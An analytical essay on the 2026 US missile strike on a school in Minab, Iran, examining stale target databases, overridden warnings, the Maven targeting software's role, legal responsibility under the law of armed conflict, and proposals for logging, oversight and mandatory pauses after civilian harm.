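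According to the same reporting, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed and flagged it in one of the unconnected tools. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. A US official gave a similar account to the Associated Press (AP) for its July reconstruction of the strike, saying that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

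The building's classification was probably older than the imagery that many accounts blame for the error. The New York Times reported that the pictures were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the building had been behind its own fence for at least three years, and the play area had been visible on Google Earth for two. An analyst noticed the change that year. Newer pictures would have helped only if somebody had asked what the building was now used for.

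### The target list, the warnings and Maven

Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's data, according to preliminary findings reported by the New York Times. They were supposed to check that data and update any that was old with imagery from the mapping agency, NGA. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

The contents of the target record are also unclear. One of the Post's sources said the record identified the building as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. The Decoder describes a naval facility. The accounts could differ because they refer to different entries or different versions of one entry, or because of faulty memories. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, but a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if this one had not been on a list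 already.

In the most damaging report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen writes that senior commanders received database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but went ahead for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, and Common Dreams reports that they meant targets "needed to be re-vetted". Both articles rely on CNN's three sources. If those sources are right, the software worked as intended and the commanders overrode its warnings.

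Maven's role is less clear. The Post reported in March that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven's recommendations for the first day included the school site, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Work on the target list took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

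Officials had told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The two accounts are compatible, because a wrong classification that existed before Maven could pass into its recommendations, and a busy officer might then assume that someone had checked it. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was added to an AI-generated list "without adequate human supervision". But nobody has shown publicly whether the school would have been on the first day's list without Maven.

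The last checks before the attack are the least documented. US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone started it. According to the Post, a commander with three stars or more normally approves a target, and the name of the person who approved this one is not public.

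### The attack and the death toll

Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and staff in Minab started phoning parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at around 10:45. But Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, quotes a teacher who was in the yard when the first missile hit at around 11:16, and a father told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20, just before the attack. The later time seems more likely, which would mean that the missiles struck about an hour and a half after the war began, while children were still waiting for their parents.

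Amnesty International found evidence that guided weapons struck the school building directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound. This suggests that somebody had selected the building, and makes it less likely that a missile aimed at the base went astray. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video from the site appeared to show a Tomahawk missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has. But President Trump has said, "I don't think it was us."

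| Count by | Killed | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, quoted in March | At least 175 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | Airwars |
| Amnesty International | 156, including over 120 children | Amnesty International |
| Iranian state media, quoted in July | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157, including 123 children | EconoTimes |
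| Airwars, October | At least 157, including 123 children | Airwars |

The lower figures are more reliable. Airwars identified all 157 people by name, although it allows for as many as 168 deaths. After further inquiries, the prosecutor reduced the official total from 168 to 156, even though "168" had become a national slogan and officials seldom lower a number that helps their own government's case. CNN probably mistook the earlier total for the number of children. The UN mission's figures match Airwars' exactly, so one may have relied on the other. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys, although many reports call the building a girls' school.

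The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*).

### People, databases or software

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor on 18 March, Albergotti (2026) reported that people had caused the error. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that analysts had missed changes in the satellite pictures and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can.

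AP's July reconstruction shifts the blame from individual analysts to the organisation. One analyst had reached the right conclusion, but the system for sharing and reviewing such findings had failed. Bloomberg's July report attributes part of that failure to the unconnected databases. Its later investigation also cites excessive trust in Maven and the absence of specialists in civilian harm.

The later accounts deserve more weight, since some of their sources had seen the internal review. But those sources have interests too, and an official from one agency may prefer to blame another agency or software. Albergotti's argument also has a gap, because although an AI system could have found the school, AI systems were in use and none is known to have flagged it. The likely reason, which Albergotti gives, is that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets and seldom to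 recheck old, fixed ones.

An older case supports Semafor's point that this kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

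### Which safeguard would have caught it

Sharing the analyst's note would have been the easiest remedy and probably the most reliable, since the analyst had already done the difficult part in 2019. If the note had automatically put a hold on the database entry, planners would have had seven years to resolve it.

Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence, so dates on the records would not have been enough. A stronger rule would stop the software from adding a target to a strike list unless someone had verified the target in the past year. A named officer could override the rule but would have to give a reason in writing.

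Fresh imagery would have shown the entrances and the sports field. But reviewers look at a picture with the existing label in mind, and a walled building beside a naval base looks much as they expect. Comparing old and new pictures makes the change easier to see. Albergotti reports that reviewers usually check targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a software comparison if something seems odd. The comparison is most useful when a building seems odd to nobody, as in Minab, so it should not have depended on a reviewer's suspicion.

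A check of public sources would very likely have identified the school too, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But small schools may not be on any map, and an adversary could list a missile store as a school. An analyst should therefore review any match, and the absence of a match should not count as clearance.

A slower tempo would have helped only if staff had used the time for such checks. At half an hour per target, 20 reviewers could have rechecked 1,000 targets in about a day, and the United States had been preparing for weeks. Commanders may have had good reasons to attack that morning, but they could have left out the targets that nobody had rechecked, since a fixed target such as a naval building could be struck the next day.

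Several of these checks together would miss far fewer errors than any one alone, provided they use different evidence. If five independent checks each caught 70 percent of such errors, about one error in 400 would get past all of them (0.3⁵).

### The civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon now has fewer people whose job is to look for civilians. In late 2022 Congress directed it to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Intercept (2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, and that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate Minab.

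Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the centre, told AP that the cuts stopped its work updating the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. Staff already knew the lists were out of date. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike.

The wrong classification dates from 2019 or earlier, before the cuts, and nobody had corrected it by January 2025, when all 40 of the centre's staff were in place. But the cuts removed people who might have questioned it. The programme called for current maps of where civilians were before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but people who worked in it told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger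 team would have prevented the deaths in Yemen and Iran.

### Central Command's changes

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), a summary of another Bloomberg report, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

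These changes address the right problem, and the public information is the most valuable part because it does not come from the military's database. The work should also be manageable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have changed use, and that the new check flags seven of them along with 50 sites that are still military. If one reviewer spent 30 minutes on each flagged site, a team of twenty could finish all 57 in about an hour and a half.

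The AI checks may not be independent, because the platform that recommends a target now also reassesses it. If both functions start from the same record and use the same language model, they can make the same mistakes. A more independent check would give a different model the coordinates and recent images, without the existing label, and ask what is there. An analyst could then compare its answer with the record.

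More flags will also achieve little if commanders can dismiss them as easily as they reportedly dismissed the earlier warnings. Maven cannot correct the official databases, so a flag raised in Maven could stay there while the master record remains wrong, which is roughly what happened to the analyst's note in 2019. Someone needs to be responsible for entering each confirmed correction in those databases.

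Central Command could measure the improvement by testing the system on a few hundred buildings that have changed use, with their old classifications restored. It does not seem to have published results from such a test, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new version would catch most errors like the one at Minab or only a few.

### An investigation that nobody outside can read

Michigan Public (2026) reported that the formal investigation began in March and was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command has held since. A US official told Cohen that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years.

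Cohen also reports a dispute about the separate damage assessment that the military normally carries out in three stages after a strike. Analysts finished the first two stages within a week, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA usually examines all the available imagery and intelligence. The US official said that the independent investigation replaced the third stage. Cohen's other sources said that both could have gone ahead, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. That would have kept useful lessons from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

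Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow asked again on 13 October, and two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon does not seem to have released the findings since. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

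The military has discussed Maven's part in particular strikes before. Central Command's then technology chief said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. In a later review, the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

### What an investigator must be able to recover

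Amnesty International argues that an investigation should examine how AI may have contributed at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. Interviews alone cannot establish this, because officers who handled hundreds of targets in a few days are unlikely to remember one of them accurately, and some have reason to remember their own part favourably. The investigator also needs records that the system saved at the time.

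| What the system should save | What it would settle about Minab |
|---|---|
| The data as it stood | How the record described the building, and when someone had last verified it |
| Warnings and notes | Who dismissed the warnings, for what reason, and who could open the 2019 note |
| Model and software versions | Which detector, language model and ranking settings were running |
| Prompts and searches | Whether anyone asked about schools nearby or only about naval sites |
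| Outputs | Whether Maven recommended the school building itself or the whole compound |
| Edits | Whether an officer changed the description or the coordinates |
| Approvals | Who approved the target, when, and which evidence they had opened |

The system has to save the data before anyone corrects it. Otherwise, an analyst who relabels the building as a school after the strike also erases the evidence of what planners saw. The system should save outputs as well as prompts, since rerunning a prompt may not reproduce the same output.

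Saved versions would also let an investigator test what Maven contributed. First, they could restore the February system, change only the school's classification and see whether the site drops off the recommended list. If it does, the wrong record was necessary for the recommendation. Next, planners who have not seen Maven's ranking could draw up a first-day target list from the same wrong records. If they also include the school, Maven probably contributed speed and false reassurance more than the choice of target. Both tests are now difficult unless somebody kept a copy, because Maven no longer includes Claude and has changed in dozens of other ways since the strike.

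Storage is not a serious obstacle. Even on the day the campaign used 20 billion tokens, the text took up only about 80 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. Thirty-eight days at that rate would come to about three terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Pictures and video need far more space, but the military already archives those, so the log only has to record exactly which ones the system and its users opened.

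Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the log. The system could immediately send each new entry to a second archive run by an office outside the command that carries out the strikes. Central Command could still ask that office to restrict sensitive material, but could not delete or rewrite it.

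## Deciding who is responsible and who can check

A complete log of the Minab strike would show who approved the target and what evidence they had opened, but not whether any of them broke the law. That depends on duties that long predate the software, and on the difference between a state breaking a rule and a person committing a crime.

### Duties that apply with any tool

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, places the same duties on a force whether or not it plans with Maven. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, applies the main ones to Minab. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The people who plan or approve an attack must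 do everything feasible to verify that the target qualifies, and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, for instance in their choice of weapon. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Nobody may attack the eight lorries in the warehouse yard if they carry flour, however few people the attack would kill. If they carry missiles, the yard is a lawful target, but the commander still has to find out whether anyone sleeps in the warehouse.

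A wrong label also undermines the proportionality check. If a record describes a school as an empty naval building, staff will expect no civilian deaths and the attack will pass the check. Verification matters most because the later judgements rely on it.

These rules appear in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the general duty of precaution as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. States disagree about how much the duty requires. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets a standard of good-faith judgement based on the information available at the time (Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*). Other countries, including Australia, France and the Netherlands, read the duty as requiring accurate intelligence about protected places before an attack. An officer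 who trusted an old database could more easily meet the American standard.

### What is feasible with faster software

A common legal definition of "feasible" is what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking military as well as humanitarian considerations into account. AI changes what is practically possible and can also change the circumstances.

Suppose checking a target by hand takes 30 minutes, so 100 targets take 50 hours. New software cuts each check to ten minutes and also finds many more targets. The staff could now check 300 targets properly in the same 50 hours. If the commander orders 1,000 attacks instead, the staff have only three minutes to check each target, less than a third of the time the faster check takes.

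The staff in this example are short of time only because of the commander's decision. That is a poor excuse when the target is a building, which will not move. According to Just Security, the "everything feasible" standard is hard to reconcile with data that was years out of date, for a fixed site that US forces could observe and whose change of use was visible in unclassified pictures. But when the target is a mobile launcher that is about to fire, a few minutes of checking may be all that is feasible, and waiting may also lead to deaths.

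The law therefore requires more of forces with better tools. A headquarters whose software can compare old and new images in a minute has to explain why nobody ran the comparison, while a militia without satellites does not. This could discourage some forces from buying checking tools, but the standard has always depended on resources, and a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day usually has enough to recheck them.

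### Minab and the responsibility of the state

Just Security finds two separate breaches at Minab. First, the missiles struck a civilian building, which on its face violates the principle of distinction whatever the staff believed, although American doctrine accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as a defence. The second breach is the failure to verify the target. This finding is stronger because a belief based on a record that nobody checked is hard to call reasonable, even under the American approach.

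According to the analysis, a military lawyer's review based on the same record would have missed the error. The analysis also raises the question of whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the two that followed. If officers had programmed all three in advance, nobody may have had a chance to stop the second and third.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even without proof that any officer had a guilty mind. If its forces break a rule, it owes reparation, such as compensation and rehabilitation, and it must investigate possible war crimes. The United States has often made voluntary payments instead, without admitting wrongdoing, as Kumar writes.

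### When a mistake becomes a crime

Negligence can make a state responsible without making anyone a war criminal, because criminal law punishes individuals, usually for choices they made. An officer who never thought to check the date on a record may have made a terrible mistake, but did not choose to endanger children.

| State of mind | What it would mean at Minab | Did the state break the law? | Did a person commit a war crime? |
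|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | Officers checked current evidence and the school still looked military | Disputed | No |
| Negligence | Officers should have checked, but the danger did not occur to them | Yes | No, though neglect of duty is an offence in US military law |
| Recklessness | Someone knew the record might well be wrong and approved the attack anyway | Yes | Disputed |
| Intent | Someone knew it was a school | Yes | Yes |

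The legal argument about Minab is mostly about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2003 that a person who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully", and Kumar of Human Rights Watch thinks this standard could apply. Just Security reads the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, as requiring intent and knowledge. In the US military, "willfully" generally means deliberately. After American aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some of its personnel had broken the rules, but said this was not a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

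In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission on Iran took the broader view. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission called this failure "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*) and concluded that the United States had acted wilfully because it had been reckless.

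The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's, and the US government did not reply to its request for information. The mission also attributed the crime to the United States as a whole, whereas a prosecutor would have to show what a particular officer knew.

Some lawyers who do not defend the war also doubt the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) finds the analysis unconvincing, although its writer has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran have all committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is the charge of launching an indiscriminate attack. The classic example is shelling a whole town without aiming at anything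 military, but at Minab the missiles seem to have hit a building that somebody had selected. The mission could answer that a school does not become a military objective just because a database lists it as one, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a court to accept that.

In March, Just Security saw no sign that commanders had received a specific warning, but in July CNN reported that they had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If that is right, it brings the case closer to recklessness, although a general warning about old records does not show that they knew this building was a school.

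The number of targets complicates the question of what counts as a reckless risk. Suppose each of 1,000 old target records independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. A commander might call that risk small for any one attack, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 records is wrong is over 99.9 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A commander who skips the recheck for the whole list is therefore accepting an almost certain mistake. Criminal courts usually judge one attack at a time, so they may find it difficult to take this cumulative risk into account.

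More than 100 legal experts based in the United States said in April that the strike probably violated the law, and could be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged. That still seems the most defensible position while the Pentagon's report remains secret. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) likewise first examines whether the strike broke the law, and leaves American accountability to *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) warns more generally that this body of law cannot provide the clarity people want immediately after civilians die.

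A court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic than a war crimes trial. Under Article 92 of the US military code, prosecutors would have to prove that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that they intended to hit a school. Just Security notes that Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency or an engineer at a software company.

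### An update that nobody retested

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a killing by an autonomous weapon. The programmer did not choose the victim, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. With decision-support software, the worry is that too many people contribute, so an analyst, a developer, a supplier and a commander can each blame somebody else.

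People usually reply that armed forces solved this problem long ago by making commanders responsible for everything their units do. For example, a navy may remove a captain from command if the ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep.

A hypothetical case can test both arguments. A supplier updates its targeting software, and the release note mentions only "improved prioritisation". After the update, the warehouse yard rises from 240th place on the target list to 12th. Nobody repeats the tests. Analysts had planned to recheck the yard before any attack, but the attack now takes place the next morning, before they have done so, and kills eight drivers delivering flour.

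| Who | Their part in the mistake | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Labelled the lorries "missile carriers" on weak evidence | Retraining, or discipline for hiding the doubt |
| Developer | Changed the ranking without trying it on realistic lists | Probably nothing outside the company |
| Supplier | Delivered the update with a vague note | A contract dispute or the loss of the contract |
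| Officer in charge of the system | Installed it without retesting | Dereliction, if retesting was clearly this officer's duty |
| Commander | Approved the attack without asking when anyone last checked the yard | Loss of command or dereliction, and a war crime only if recklessness is enough and someone can prove it |

The state is responsible and owes the drivers' families reparation if its staff failed to take feasible precautions, whichever of these people was most at fault.

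There may well be a gap in responsibility under criminal law. Nobody intended to kill civilians, and perhaps nobody consciously took the risk. Command responsibility, in its strict legal sense, makes superiors liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, so it does not fill this gap if no subordinate committed one. Just Security says the doctrine would also be hard to apply to Minab because the commander must have known of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. But that is close to the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors, whereas for military commanders it is enough that they should have known.

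People who say that command responsibility already solves the problem often mean, more broadly, that a commander can lose a job or face discipline without having committed a war crime. They are right about that, and the prospect of such penalties may do more to change behaviour than a remote possibility of prosecution. Such penalties work best when somebody has assigned each duty in advance. Britain's JSP 936 requires retesting after an update and requires a senior officer to accept the risk when a system enters use. Such rules let an investigator ask a named person why a test did not take place, when the officer who installed the update could otherwise truthfully say that testing was somebody else's job.

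The wrong person can also be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. In this case, that could be a junior reviewer who had 14 seconds to approve the yard. A fairer investigation would start with the officer who installed the update and whoever set the pace of review, because they could most easily have prevented the mistake.

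Small changes in the facts would shift the blame. If the release note had warned that the new ranking ignored the age of records, and the officer had installed it anyway, the officer's decision would look more like recklessness. If the supplier had known of the fault and hidden it, most of the blame would shift to the supplier.

### Where the rules for autonomous weapons stop

Most special rules for military AI apply to weapons. The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, unless an exemption applies. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected does not need this review, nor does software that only ranks targets, because it is not a weapon. A force could therefore automate every step before the operator's final selection of a target without triggering the review.

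The directive's requirement for new testing when a weapon's software changes would have helped in the hypothetical case. The House defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend the Pentagon's policy to planning, target selection, the matching of weapons to targets and recommendations to attack, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). If the retesting rule came with that extension, it would probably matter more than the requirement for "appropriate" human judgement, because an auditor can establish whether a test took place much more easily than whether a person's judgement was appropriate.

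Legal reviews of new weapons have a similar limit. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States also reviews its weapons, although the treaty does not bind it. States have not agreed whether targeting software is a "method of warfare". There is a good case for counting it as one, since a change in how it ranks targets can decide which buildings a force attacks first. But almost any such software would pass a review of its design alone, because it has lawful uses. For a review to be useful, reviewers would have to check error rates, set conditions for use, and repeat the review after major updates.

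International negotiations have also concentrated on weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. A system that recommends targets for a person to approve will fall outside the rules unless the drafters define autonomous weapons broadly.

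The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It has also given broader advice on military AI. Hudson cites its recommendation that armed forces review operations afterwards, and retest or suspend an AI system if its reliability, safety or legality is in doubt. This advice applies to Maven as well as to robots, but it is not binding.

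The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. Its rules on record-keeping and human oversight therefore apply to software that ranks job applicants but not to software that ranks military targets. If a product has both civilian and military uses, the Act still covers the civilian ones. Makers of general models also have duties under the Act when they sell them in Europe. Those duties may produce useful documents about a model, but they do not cover how a military headquarters uses it.

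Rules written only for autonomous weapons would have changed nothing at Minab, where people were involved at every known step. Starting with autonomous weapons still makes some sense, because they remove the last human decision before an attack.

### Congress, inspectors and courts

Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the House Armed Services Committee that the attack on the school "correlated" with a US strike, as Lotz reports. President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". Neither statement is a formal acceptance of responsibility, but Cooper made his to a committee that could question him.

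Kumar writes that more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked by letter whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a possible war crime. The Pentagon can leave a letter unanswered, but a subpoena or a condition on funding is harder to ignore. Congress could, for instance, hold back part of Maven's budget until the relevant committees have received the full investigation.

The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified records and report to Congress without waiting for a leak. But the law lets the defence secretary block an inquiry into matters such as operational plans or intelligence to protect national security, provided he explains the decision to Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others.

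Data about a country's own citizens needs a different kind of oversight. The Pentagon's intelligence rules limit how its agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans. Under these rules, analysts are also expected to keep their searches narrow. Congressional committees and agency lawyers check compliance. A special court oversees some electronic surveillance, but generally not data that agencies buy from commercial brokers.

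These rules mostly cover single acts, such as collecting a record or searching for a name. A model can combine a phone's location, a purchase and a social media post, each held lawfully by the agency, into a profile that no analyst asked for. An overseer who sees the analyst's question but not the model's searches would miss this.

Courts offer little to the victims of a strike. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in 1992 because the law bars suits over combat in wartime. In 2010 another appeals court refused to decide whether the United States had been wrong to destroy a medicine factory in Sudan, treating it as a political question. The International Criminal Court normally has no jurisdiction over Minab,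 since neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. American law gives a company much better access to judges over a lost contract than it gives the families of children killed in Minab. Anthropic filed two lawsuits within a week of its formal designation as a supply-chain risk.

That leaves public reporting, which has produced most of what outsiders know about the strike. But reporters could not see what was on an officer's screen. After a six-month delay, the Pentagon could publish a few figures, such as how many recommendations its staff refused and how many targets turned out to be wrong. An enemy would learn little from these totals, but Congress and the public could see whether human review was catching mistakes.

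### A mandatory pause after grave harm

None of these checks automatically stops a force from using the same system the next day. Hudson proposes that Congress require a system to be suspended in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approvals, and the Pentagon would have to explain the system's role publicly. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams may agree on an "error budget" for a service and stop releasing new versions when failures exceed it.

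A pause could cost lives in a war. If an error in a list of buildings triggered a pause and pilots lost their warnings about air defences, the rule would do more harm than good. Staff might also return to slower manual methods that make more mistakes. An enemy that knew about the rule could fake evidence, or move civilians close to military sites, to trigger a pause.

A narrow rule would address much of this objection. After Minab, the pause could have covered only fixed targets whose records nobody had checked in the past year, and it could have ended for each target once a person had verified it. The campaign averaged about 342 targets a day (13,000 ÷ 38). Even if all of them had needed a 30-minute check, the checks would have taken 171 hours a day, or between seven and eight reviewers on duty at all times. The rule would therefore have slowed some attacks but not halted the campaign.

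Secrecy is a more serious problem for the public explanation, because details of a targeting error can reveal intelligence sources or weaknesses in the software. Reviewers with security clearance could receive the full record first, and the public could get a shorter account by a fixed date. An account such as "The building had become a school, the database still listed it as military, and nobody checked" would reveal very little that an enemy could use. In 2021, the Pentagon explained its mistaken strike in Kabul within a month.

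The hardest part of writing the rule is settling who decides whether the evidence is credible. The command that carried out the strike has an interest in doubting it, and after Minab the president at first blamed Iran. An office outside that command should therefore decide, with a low threshold for a short pause and a higher one for extending it. The defence secretary could keep the power to override a pause in an emergency if he gave Congress his reasons in writing. Such a rule takes effect only after a disaster, so it could not have saved the children in Minab, but it could have protected people in any other building that was on the list because of an equally old record.
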